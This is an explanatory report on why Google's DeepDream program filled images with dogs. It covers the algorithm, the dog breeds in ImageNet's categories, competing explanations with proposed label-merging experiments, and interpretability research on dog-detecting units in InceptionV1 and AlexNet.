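# Why DeepDream filled images with dogs

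## What DeepDream does to an image

DeepDream, a program that a small team at Google released in 2015, alters a photograph little by little so that an image-recognition network responds to it more strongly. The altered photographs filled with dog faces, eyes, and limbless creatures made of snouts and fur. The usual explanation, which Aaron Hertzmann sets out in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020), is that the network had learned from a collection of pictures with unusually many dog breeds, 120 of its 1,000 categories.

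Even if that explanation is right, it is incomplete, because the pictures also depend on how the program uses the network after training. Changing one setting makes the same trained network produce brushstrokes instead of dogs.

### The network

An image classifier takes in a photograph and gives a score to each category in a fixed list. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. These numbers then pass through a stack of layers. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post that introduced the DeepDream technique, says there are typically between 10 and 30 layers.

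Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number from a small patch of the layer below by a weight and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. This output is the unit's activation, and a high activation means that the patch closely matches the pattern the weights pick out. In the networks discussed here, the same weights apply at every position, so a single detector, such as one for a curved edge, covers the whole photograph. Such a detector is called a channel, though people often call the whole channel a "unit" too.

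The network's weights start random, and training sets them. A computer runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the label, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more photographs, millions of times. This training produces a rough hierarchy. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe first layers that respond to edges and corners, middle layers that respond to components such as a door or a leaf, and final layers that respond to entire buildings or trees. Researchers call the properties that units respond to features. Broadly, the network learns a feature because that feature helps to tell the labels apart.

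By default, the public DeepDream code used GoogLeNet, an image classifier now better known as InceptionV1. GoogLeNet had won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. It was trained on the contest's 1.28 million training photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories that the organisers had fixed in 2012.

### How the program came out

Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Google's Zurich office on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results, and was interested in neural networks on the side. According to Arthur I. Miller's *DeepDream*, an article adapted from his book on machine art, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on May 18, 2015 and began programming. The date is uncertain because *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) includes an early picture dated May 16. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had wanted the network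 to sharpen a real photograph by adding detail. It added details, "but not the ones I expected". The first subject was a cat, cropped from a picture of a cat and a beagle. The resulting cat had two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. He posted several pictures on an internal Google site, where colleagues in California, who were still at work, shared them with each other.

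In June one of the pictures reached Reddit under the caption "This image was generated by a computer on its own". Next Nature's *Computer Generated… Errrmm?* (2015) described the creature in it as a cross between a squirrel, a sea lion and a slug. Vice reported at the time that Reddit users were arguing over whether a human artist had faked the picture. Google published its blog post on June 18 (some press reports give June 17). Mordvintsev wrote it with Christopher Olah, then an intern, and the engineer Mike Tyka. They called the technique Inceptionism, after the network's architecture. Vice's later article, *Google's Psychedelic AI Art Takes Twitter by Storm*, traced the Reddit creature to the same project.

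The code came out on July 1. In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) invited people to choose their own layers and plug in other networks, but most people seem to have done neither. Samim Winiger, a programmer quoted in Business Insider's *Google released their AI dream code*, pointed out that most of the pictures under the hashtag came from a single network, and said this was why there were so many similar "puppyslugs". People's impression of what DeepDream does is based largely on its default settings.

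### The algorithm, step by step

The released code is a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, named after the software library it runs on, and it is short. The user supplies a photograph and picks a layer. The default, inception_4c/output, lies about halfway up the network and has 512 channels. One step of the program then goes like this:

1. Shift the whole picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, wrapping it around at the edges.
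2. Run the picture forward through the network as far as the chosen layer, and record the activations there. The layers above, including the one that scores the categories, play no part.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves.
4. Carry this gradient backwards through the lower layers to the pixels. The result is a number for each colour value of each pixel, which gives the direction and rate at which the layer's overall response would change if that value went up slightly.
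5. Change the pixels in proportion to those numbers, scaled so that the average change is 1.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Then undo the shift.

The third item, the central step of the program, is a single line of code that sets the gradient equal to the activations. Normally a programmer writes down a quantity to maximize and lets the computer work out the gradient, but here the programmer writes the gradient and the reader has to infer the quantity. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, then half the sum of their squares, ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …), has a gradient of a₁ with respect to the first activation, a₂ with respect to the second, and so on. Setting the gradient equal to the activations therefore maximizes the sum of their squares. The notebook's stated aim is to maximize the "L2 norm", the square root of that sum, but the rescaling in the last item removes the difference.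 *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, gives the DeepDream objective as the layer squared.

Because DeepDream squares the activations, a unit with an activation of 10 gets ten times the push of a unit with an activation of 1, and a unit at zero gets none. The program therefore strengthens features in proportion to how strongly the network already detects them. Mordvintsev and colleagues described this as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Their example is a cloud that looks a little like a bird. One step makes the cloud slightly more bird-like, which raises the bird-related activations, so the next step pushes harder in the same direction. Repeating this produces a detailed bird.

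DeepDream changes the photograph and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. Miller presents this as Mordvintsev's great idea, which gives him a little too much credit. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the technique to earlier work by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others, who called it activation maximization. Researchers had mostly used it to find an image that strongly activates one chosen unit. DeepDream applies it to all the units of a layer at once, usually starting from a real photograph, so nobody specifies what should appear.

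The remaining code consists of tricks for getting good pictures. The simplest is rescaling the gradient. Gradients differ in size between layers and between networks, and dividing by the average lets the same step size work for all of them. Rescaling also keeps the changes small, since ten steps of 1.5 can change the average pixel by at most 15 levels. Small changes can still add a lot to an image. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) includes a picture of a dish of meatballs that DeepDream has turned into dog heads, and from a distance it looks much like the original.

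The random shifts suppress noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that a program that only pushes pixels towards higher activations tends to produce fine-grained static, which excites the units strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Moving the picture relative to that grid before every step blurs the checkerboard out. A pattern then builds up only if it raises the activations at many different alignments, which an eye can do more easily than static.

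The program takes ten steps at each of four picture sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. Each size is 1.4 times as large as the one before. For the notebook's example, a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide, the widths are roughly 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels. The program begins with the smallest copy, subtracts the original to isolate what it has added, then enlarges these additions and adds them to the original at the next size up. Since a detector covers a fixed number of pixels, an eye that forms on the smallest copy ends up about 2.7 times as wide as one that forms at full size, which is why small faces appear inside larger ones. Without the different sizes, all the patterns appear at the same scale, a fault that TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for a later version, points out in its own first attempt.

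The choice of layer affects the subject matter more than any other setting. A unit low in the network draws on only a few pixels, so it can match no more than an edge or a bit of texture, and strengthening a whole layer of these units covers the photograph in strokes. With the layer inception_3b/5x5_reduce, the sky looks like an impressionist painting. Units further up draw on a wider area and on combinations of the simpler features, so they can match an eye or a snout. The dogs appear at this level, and the lowest layers would not produce them however many dog photographs the training set contained.

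### How a common feature takes over

The program strengthens everything the layer responds to, including umbrellas, so none of this favours dogs in particular. The following toy calculation, devised for this report and far simpler than any real network, shows how one kind of thing can still crowd out the rest.

In a simple example, a layer has four units. Three respond to an eye pattern and one to an umbrella pattern, and each activation equals the strength of its pattern in the picture. The strengths are e for the eyes and u for the umbrella, and both start at 1. The objective is half the sum of the squared activations, ½(3e² + u²), so its gradient is 3e for the eyes and u for the umbrella. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3e to e and 0.1u to u, so the eye pattern grows by a factor of 1.3 per step and the umbrella pattern by 1.1.

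| Steps taken | Eye pattern | Umbrella pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The umbrella and eye patterns were equally strong in the starting picture. The eyes' only advantage was that more units respond to them, and this advantage compounded with each step. A stronger start only delays the eyes' lead. An umbrella pattern that begins six times as strong as the eye pattern is still ahead after ten steps but falls behind at the eleventh. The starting photograph has a similar influence on real DeepDream pictures. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and that birds and insects appear in pictures of leaves.

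The toy leaves out a good deal, including the nonlinearity of real units. Real units output zero until a pattern is strong enough, so some patterns never start to grow. They also respond to combinations of features, so one pattern can help or block another. The toy also leaves out the rescaling of steps, which makes the average pixel change by the same amount every time. With rescaling, the runaway growth in the table can't happen, although the eyes would still take the larger share of each change. The squaring isn't essential, and TensorFlow's tutorial maximizes the average activation instead. If the toy adds up the activations without squaring them, the eyes gain 0.3 and the umbrella gains 0.1 at every step. After ten steps the eyes still lead, but by a smaller margin, 4 to 2.

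The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, but Hertzmann offers a reason to expect something like it. The training categories include plenty of household objects, which seldom turn up in the pictures, and he suggests this is perhaps because they look so different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. On this view, an eye detector helps the network recognize many categories during training, while an umbrella detector helps with only one. This guess is plausible, but checking it requires looking at what the units in the real network respond to.

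A longer experiment in the notebook feeds DeepDream's output back in as the next input, enlarged by about 5 percent, a hundred times in a row. After a while the starting image no longer matters, and random noise would work as well as a photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues remark that some patterns come up more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, much as rain that falls anywhere in a valley drains into the same river. In the toy, every picture with any trace of an eye belongs to the eyes' basin, if the program runs for long enough.

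DeepDream produces dogs when the user expresses no preference, but the same network can produce other imagery. The notebook also shows how to use a second photograph, such as a picture of flowers, as a guide. The program then pushes the original picture's activations towards the best-matching ones from the guide, instead of strengthening whatever activations the picture already has. The artist Mario Klingemann, who told Bailey that he wanted to get out of "PuppySlug territory", switched off selected activations and got interesting textures.

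### Why the creatures are slugs

DeepDream produced dog-like creatures known as dogslugs, or puppyslugs. Hawranke and Scherffig pick out their snouts, eyes and fur; most lack legs. The program's objective explains much of this. It adds up activations over every position in the picture, so each extra snout raises the total, even right beside another. It has no term for having one head per body, or a body at all. The program can therefore raise the total by making any muzzle-like curve in the photograph look more like a muzzle, whatever is next to it.

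Nguyen and colleagues describe the same thing in images optimized for a single category. An image made to excite the "bell pepper" output may contain several scattered fragments of pepper but no complete one. They argue that adding another local fragment is an easy way to raise an activation, while coordinating pixel changes across a whole image is hard. But they leave open the possibility that the network learned only the shiny green skin, not the overall shape. The slugs are consistent with both explanations. DeepDream's default layer is only halfway up the network, so any information about how a whole dog fits together may well be in higher layers, which the program doesn't use at that setting.

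Heads may also be especially useful for recognising dogs. In a July 2015 article for Rhizome, Michael Connor quoted a team from the 2012 ImageNet contest that had built a dog-head detector because dogs' bodies are "highly deformable" and their heads are the part a computer can find most reliably. A dog's outline changes a lot between curling up on a sofa and leaping for a ball, but its face looks much the same. The team designed its detector by hand, so its choice is only a hint about what GoogLeNet learned from training.

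The slugs also appear with a separately trained copy of GoogLeNet, so they are not a quirk of one training run. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a later notebook that the GitHub user izgzhen reposted in 2018, applies the procedure to that copy. The details differ, but the "DogSlugs" return, which the notebook attributes to "the nature of the ImageNet dataset".

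## Evidence from the training data

The name ImageNet refers to two collections of photographs. The full ImageNet has about 14 million photographs under 21,841 headings. Its makers took the headings from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, from "animal" down to "Yorkshire terrier". GoogLeNet was trained on the much smaller challenge set, which uses 1,000 of those headings as its categories. The challenge's organisers added most of the dog breeds to this set in 2012.

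### How the dogs got in

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the categories. For the first contest, in 2010, they picked categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of the 1,000 because a new task required programs to locate the object in the picture, and some categories, such as "New Zealand beach", are hard to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test how well programs could tell apart categories that look alike, a task called fine-grained classification, and the list stayed the same after that.

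ImageNet's published categories for 2011 include 32 kinds of domestic dog, such as the basenji and the Yorkshire terrier. The 2012 categories include 118. Adjustable wrench, hacksaw, raccoon and cloud were among the categories removed to make room, so the network that became famous for finding animals in clouds had no cloud category. Some broad dog categories were also removed because no category may contain another. For instance, Pembroke and Cardigan replaced corgi.

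It is less clear why the organisers picked dogs. Earlier fine-grained datasets had used birds or clothing, and Hertzmann writes in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* that "for whatever reason, they chose dogs". Hawranke and Scherffig suggest that kennel clubs had already done much of the work by defining what each breed should look like. Breeds also make a hard test, because two dogs of different breeds can look more alike than two of the same breed. In *Fine-grained Categorization*, Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013) point out that different breeds of husky look nearly the same, while Great Danes come in several colours.

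Göring and colleagues competed in a separate contest that the organisers ran in 2012 on dog breeds alone. GoogLeNet's dogs came from the main contest's list. Connor's article for Rhizome was nearly right in tracing DeepDream's dogs to the side contest, which used the same breeds but had only 20,580 training photographs.

### Counting the dogs

Russakovsky and colleagues give the number of breeds as 120, but some sources give 118. The official category list, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, has 118 domestic breeds and three wild relatives: the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog. The sources that give 118 are probably leaving out the wild species. The organisers' 120 includes at least some of them, since the dhole is one of the 90 "breeds" added in 2012. The African hunting dog also appears as a wrong guess for an Italian greyhound on a results page from ISI, a University of Tokyo team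 in the side contest. The full list comes to 121, so the official count must omit one. One category is about 0.1% of the data, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

Dogs are 12 percent of the categories, but their share of the photographs could be different. Each category has between 732 and 1,300 training photographs, so the 120 dog categories could hold 7 to 12 percent of the 1,281,167 total. In *Pelee*, a paper on a small network for mobile phones, Wang, Li and Ling (2018) copied the dog categories out of the challenge set to make a smaller dataset for testing design choices. They counted 150,466 training photographs, or 11.7 percent of the total, so Hertzmann's figure of 12 percent is about right.

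The 12 percent figure is based on labels. Each photograph has only one label, whatever else is in it, and the list also includes "dogsled" and "muzzle", so the share of photographs with a dog in them is probably a little higher. The share of the network's units that respond to dogs could be much larger or smaller than 12 percent.

Hawranke and Scherffig make a stronger claim, that five of the ten largest categories are dogs and that the Yorkshire terrier comes first. But no category has more than 1,300 photographs, and many have exactly that number. *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) describes a sample of every tenth category, most of which have 1,300. If the sample is typical, hundreds of categories tie for first place, and the top ten depends on how somebody sorted the list. Dog categories average 1,254 photographs, slightly fewer than the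 1,285 average for the other 880 categories, so the abundance of dogs comes entirely from the number of breeds.

Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote in Google's blog post that their network "was trained mostly on images of animals". If they meant the challenge set, this is wrong. Animals account for 398 of its 1,000 categories, and even if each of those had the full 1,300 photographs, animal photographs would make up only 40 percent of the set.

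The list divides animals more finely than objects. It has 59 kinds of bird and 17 kinds of snake, but only one category each for umbrellas and teapots. Dogs are an extreme case even among animals, with twice as many categories as birds, while domestic cats have only five.

### Three explanations

The usual explanation is that DeepDream produced many dogs because its network's training data contained many dogs. This is incomplete without an account of how the data led to the dogs in the images. People have proposed three different accounts, often without separating them.

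The simplest explanation is that the network was trained on so many pictures of dogs. Hertzmann gives this explanation, which he credits to one of ImageNet's co-authors, and compares the network to a person who saw dogs during 12 percent of their waking life and so had "dogs on the brain".

The number of dog photographs can't explain the effect by itself. The network is trained with 120 separate breed labels and no general "dog" label, and each breed label is about as common as "umbrella". Any 120 categories of household objects would contain roughly as many photographs as the 120 breeds, yet teapots and umbrellas don't dominate DeepDream's images. The combined number of dog photographs can matter only if the breeds share visible features.

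The rarity of people in DeepDream pictures, which Hertzmann notes, is also hard to explain by how often things appear in the training photographs. He points out that only three categories are kinds of person, one of them the scuba diver. But the list also includes bikinis, sombreros, lab coats and wigs, which people are presumably wearing in many of the photographs. People are more likely rare in the pictures because recognising a person does little to settle which label is correct.

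Hertzmann's other suggestion, that look-alike categories share features, supplies the missing step, because photographs of all 120 breeds would strengthen the same eye and snout detectors. The earlier toy calculation showed how a pattern can win when more units detect it. Foxes, wolves and bears have similar eyes and snouts, so they would share these detectors too, and DeepDream should produce animal faces in general, most often dogs. This fits the creatures that Mordvintsev and colleagues found and named in a cloud picture: an "Admiral Dog" and a "Dog-Fish", but also a "Pig-Snail" and a "Camel-Bird".

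A third group of writers emphasizes the task of telling the breeds apart. According to Bailey, Mordvintsev explained that a lot of capacity goes to dog breeds. (Bailey's paraphrase attributes this capacity to ImageNet, but ImageNet is only the data, so the capacity must be the network's.) McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016) give the fullest version of this explanation in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*. They argue that the emphasis on breeds tuned a large part of the network to dog faces and parts, so it tends to treat other shapes as relevant to dogs too. In *Sensory Optimization*, Owain Evans also says that DeepDream pictures reflect "the distinctions the network cares most about", and that training on ImageNet requires distinguishing 120 breeds.

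The way training measures error shows why dog breeds might influence a network so much. The error on a photograph is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 labels therefore has an error of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If it learns to recognise umbrellas perfectly, its error on umbrellas falls to zero. If it learns to recognise dogs perfectly but can't tell the 120 breeds apart, it assigns each breed a probability of 1/120, and its error on dogs falls only to ln 120, or about 4.8. The network can reduce the remaining 70 percent or so of the original error only by learning finer differences, such as the shape of an ear. Since training adjusts the weights to reduce error, photographs of dogs would continue to change the weights after the network had learned to recognise umbrellas.

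In real training, however, a network learns to recognise dogs and to tell breeds apart at the same time. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the network uses many units to distinguish breeds, since different combinations of a few detectors might be enough.

GoogLeNet learned fine distinctions of this kind. Russakovsky and colleagues compared it with a trained human annotator on 1,500 test photographs, allowing five guesses for each. The annotator did slightly better overall, with an error rate of 5.1 percent to GoogLeNet's 6.8 percent. But fine-grained categories such as dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds caused 28 of the annotator's errors and only 7 of GoogLeNet's.

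It is less clear whether those distinctions depend on the heads and eyes that fill DeepDream pictures. The hand-designed head detector mentioned earlier, built by Göring and colleagues, searched for three circles in a triangle (two eyes and a nose), which is also a fair description of what DeepDream draws. When they classified breeds from the head region alone, they scored 7 percent on the contest's measure of precision, compared with 19 percent when they took the same type of feature from the whole photograph. Their detector often missed heads, particularly on dogs with dark fur, so the comparison is biased against heads. Still, it provides no evidence that telling breeds apart depends mainly on faces.

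The three explanations can all be true. The frequency of dog photographs matters only if they share features, so frequency and shared features are best treated as one explanation, in which dogs dominate because a great many photographs strengthen the same detectors. It is still unclear how much the 120 separate dog labels add to this effect.

### Networks trained on other pictures

If the training data puts the dogs there, a network trained on other pictures should produce something else. Several people have tried this.

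The closest comparison is in Google's original blog post. Mordvintsev and colleagues ran DeepDream on a version of GoogLeNet that researchers at MIT had trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. They started from random noise, so no photograph could have suggested the subject. The results were architectural. Evans mentions arches and windows, and Mordvintsev told Bailey that Places tends to bring out buildings and landscapes, while ImageNet brings out dogs and birds. Both networks have the GoogLeNet design, so the design alone can't explain the dogs. However, the ImageNet network also produced some buildings, putting towers and pagodas on horizons.

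When McCaig and colleagues used a network trained on the Comprehensive Cars dataset, car features appeared. They also gave the ordinary ImageNet network a picture of a bee as a guide, but this didn't remove the network's bias towards dogs. The output had yellow fuzz, dark eyes and dangling legs, but also dog faces, making it a hybrid of dog, bee and human face.

The artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories. He told Bailey that it tended to turn any face into a skull. Klingemann mentions only one skull category, not several kinds of skull, which suggests that a subject can take over without fine-grained labels. But a face already looks a good deal like a skull, so the starting pictures favored skulls in a way that clouds don't favor dogs.

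These dataset swaps are good evidence that the training data determines what DeepDream draws, because the subject matter changed with the data while the method stayed much the same. They are much weaker evidence about why networks trained on ImageNet produce so many dogs, because each swap changes all the proposed causes at once. In a dataset of only cars, cars are frequent, they share wheels and headlights, and the network is trained only to tell one car from another, so all three explanations predict pictures full of cars.

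The swaps are also only demonstrations, based on a few selected pictures. None of these accounts reports how often arches or cars appeared, or compares several networks trained on the same data. These omissions hardly matter for a difference as large as dogs against arches, but they would matter for a subtler one, such as a halving of the number of dogs.

### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the photographs and change only the labels. Researchers would replace the challenge set's 120 breed labels with a single label, "dog", and train GoogLeNet again from random weights. Training would then no longer reward the network for distinguishing a whippet from a saluki.

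If dogs appear so often because the same detectors help with so many photographs, they should still fill the pictures. Training adds up errors over photographs, so an eye or snout detector would remain useful for 150,466 of them. If dogs appear because the network had to learn to tell breeds apart, they should become much rarer. An intermediate result would give an idea of how much each cause contributes.

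The opposite change would keep all 120 labels but only about 11 photographs of each breed, leaving roughly as many dog photographs as one ordinary category has. The table below shows what each explanation predicts for these training sets and for the 2011 categories.

| Training set | Dog photographs | Dog labels | Prediction if shared features decide | Prediction if telling breeds apart decides |
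|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 challenge set | 150,466 | 120 | Many dogs | Many dogs |
| Breeds merged | 150,466 | 1 | Many dogs | Few dogs |
| Breeds thinned out | About 1,300 | 120 | Few dogs | More dogs than with one label |
| 2011 categories | At most 41,600 | 32 | Fewer dogs | Fewer dogs |

Merging the breeds is the most informative of these changes, but the new "dog" category would be more than a hundred times the size of any other, and the network might favour it for that reason alone. Cutting each breed to 11 photographs is harder to interpret, because the network might memorise them without learning any general dog features. A lack of dogs in its images would then prove little.

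In either case the experimenter would need to train several networks on each version of the data, then run DeepDream with each network, using the same starting pictures and layer. People who didn't know which network had made which picture could then count the dog heads.

Russakovsky and colleagues describe a 2013 contest in locating objects, for which the organisers merged fine categories into 200 broad ones, including a single "dog" category for all breeds. That contest used a different mix of photographs, so running DeepDream on a network trained for it would be only a rough version of the label-merging test. The closest published experiment in design is probably one by Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros, who compared coarse and fine ImageNet labels in 2016. They studied how well the resulting features carried over to other tasks, not what DeepDream would draw. None of the works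 that proposed the three explanations includes a label-merging test.

Training on the 2011 categories would be easier because the list already exists, but it couldn't separate the effect of dog photographs from that of dog labels. Both would fall from about 12 percent of the set to a little over 3 percent, and dozens of other categories would change as well. It would, however, show whether DeepDream would still have filled its pictures with dogs if the organisers had not changed the list in 2012.

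## Evidence from inside the network

If the training data put dogs in DeepDream's pictures, the network should have many units that respond to dogs, or at least to the eyes, snouts and fur that dogs share with other animals. One group had counted such units before DeepDream came out.

### Counting dog units

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on the ImageNet challenge set and the other on Places. AlexNet is older and simpler than InceptionV1. In the last convolutional layer, the highest one that still applies each detector across the whole photograph, 15 of the ImageNet network's 256 units responded to dogs, and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. The Places network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. This is consistent with DeepDream drawing dogs with networks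 trained on ImageNet and architecture with networks trained on Places.

To label a unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 photographs that activated it most and cropped each one to the region that caused the activation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then named what the regions had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. A label counted as reliable if more than 75 percent of the regions fitted it, and about 60 percent of the units met that standard.

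Fifteen units out of 256 is about 6 percent, half of the dogs' share of the training photographs. But if all 15 are among the units with reliable labels, dogs account for roughly a tenth of those, not counting the units for parts. Dogs therefore seem to take up about the same share of the network as of the data. That is still a lot for one kind of thing, since umbrellas would get a quarter of a unit in proportion to their share of the photographs.

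Each label is based on only the 60 photographs, out of some 200,000, that excited the unit most, so it doesn't show what excites the unit moderately. About half of the photographs came from ImageNet, so they probably included thousands of dogs, and a unit that responds to any fur could easily have dogs in all of its top 60 photographs.

Zhou and colleagues also studied why a network develops units for some objects and not others, but only in the Places network. They used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the best single clue. If the same holds for ImageNet, the number of dog photographs matters less than how much a dog detector helps with the labels. The correlation doesn't show whether the detector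 would help because it applies to so many photographs or because it helps to separate the breeds.

Changing a network's training data partway gives stronger, more direct evidence than comparing two separate sets of DeepDream pictures, because researchers can follow individual units as the data changes. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. A unit that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to waterfalls. Two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the opposite experiment, from Places to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. In each direction, a little over half of the units kept responding to the same subject, and those that changed often switched to something with a similar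 shape, texture or colour.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the automatic method that produced the labels in that experiment. The method compares the places where a unit responds most strongly with the places where people have marked one of 1,197 concepts, such as "dog" or "red". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, and any unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their area. The method can't label a unit with a concept that isn't on its list.

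### Looking at one unit

Feature visualization is another way to find out what a unit responds to. It works much like DeepDream, but the researcher maximizes the activation of one channel, summed over all positions, instead of the squared activations of a whole layer. In the DeepDream notebook, this would mean setting the gradient at the layer to 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for every other, whatever the picture contains. The other units in the layer then don't contribute to the gradient, so an umbrella unit could produce an umbrella even in a layer full of dog units.

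The resulting picture can still mislead. *Feature Visualization* gives unit 143 in the layer mixed4a as an example. (The DeepDream notebook calls this layer inception_4a and uses mixed4c by default.) The picture for this unit had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, penalizing them for resembling each other. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the unit confirmed that it responds mostly to fur texture. One showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as a dog's coat.

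Counting unit 143 as a dog-head detector would be a mistake, but the unit may still contribute to DeepDream's dogs. The first picture, made only to excite this unit, looked like a dog, so DeepDream could well draw a dog when it strengthens the unit's activation.

Other units pass the test that unit 143 failed. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah considers whether unit 409 in mixed4b detects dog heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its visualization has a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which suggests that it detects heads. According to the slides, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1, the network that made DeepDream famous, "quite well". They understood the early layers best, before those that detect dog heads, and had no complete count of the network's dog units.

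### How the network assembles a dog's head

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that InceptionV1 has "a large number of neurons" for dog-related features, without giving a count. They find the large number unsurprising because the network must tell so many breeds apart. They also read the weights connecting some of these neurons to describe how they work together. A negative weight means that activity in the lower-layer neuron suppresses the higher-layer one. The weights also vary with position, so a higher-layer neuron can respond to a snout on the left of its patch but not to one on the right.

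The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, using two mirror-image chains of units that build up the heads over three layers. Some of these units detect a head together with a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Negative weights connect the two chains at each step, so strong evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing units. In the next layer, both chains connect through positive weights to units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

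Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find this, because the network could have simply detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. It has clearly learned something about how a head fits together, although it also has some more direct connections that bypass the two chains.

The units at the end of the chain may also help explain why faces grow out of other faces in DeepDream pictures. Such a unit responds to a head facing either direction, so an optimizer may be able to raise its activation further by drawing both at once. Olah and colleagues note that the visualization of their dog-head unit has an impossible geometry. They don't connect this with DeepDream's creatures, but the same process could produce both.

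### Cars among the dogs

Some of the units that respond to dogs also respond to something unrelated. Olah and colleagues found a unit in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, although the researchers had expected another car unit.

In superposition, a network stores a feature as a pattern across several units that also help represent other features. This lets it store more features than it has units. Suppose that three units detect spaniels, huskies and pugs. A spaniel gives the activations (1, 0, 0), a husky (0, 1, 0) and a pug (0, 0, 1), while a car gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). A unit in the next layer can detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 1.2. A car then gives 0.6, while any one dog gives −0.2, which the unit outputs as zero. Another unit can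 detect spaniels by taking the first activation and subtracting half of each of the other two, which gives 1 for a spaniel and 0 for a car. The network has stored four features in three units. This fails if a spaniel and a husky appear together, because their activations add up to 2 and the car unit responds. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, like dogs and cars.

A single unit can also seem to respond to a mixture of different things. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its visualizations show these separately, with no subtle resemblance between them. A count that gives each unit one label puts a unit like this under whichever subject excites it most.

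Superposition may also add to the number of dogs. If DeepDream runs on the layer above mixed4c, a car in the photograph will activate units that mainly detect dogs, and the program can increase their activation by drawing either a car or a dog. Olah and colleagues don't test this.

### Are they really dog detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that researchers have greatly exaggerated how selective units are. They ran AlexNet on the ImageNet training photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 strongest responses were to Monarch butterflies, which makes it a Monarch detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard. But those 59 were less than 5 percent of the 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold includes far more Monarchs, but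 then over 99 percent of the photographs above it show something else.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs are so rare in the set. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to only 10 percent of the other photographs, those others would still number about 72,000, and 98 percent of its responses would be wrong.

The two sides' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a unit that detects aeroplanes, in a network trained on scenes with no "aeroplane" label. Its balanced accuracy on ImageNet photographs is 85.6 percent, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes it catches and the share of other photographs it correctly ignores. Gale and colleagues use a measure called informedness, which adds the same two shares and subtracts 1. The aeroplane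 unit's informedness is therefore 2 × 0.856 − 1, or about 0.71, while the butterfly unit's is 0.82. By this measure, the unit that Bau and colleagues count as a success is less selective than the one that Gale and colleagues count as a failure. Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology.
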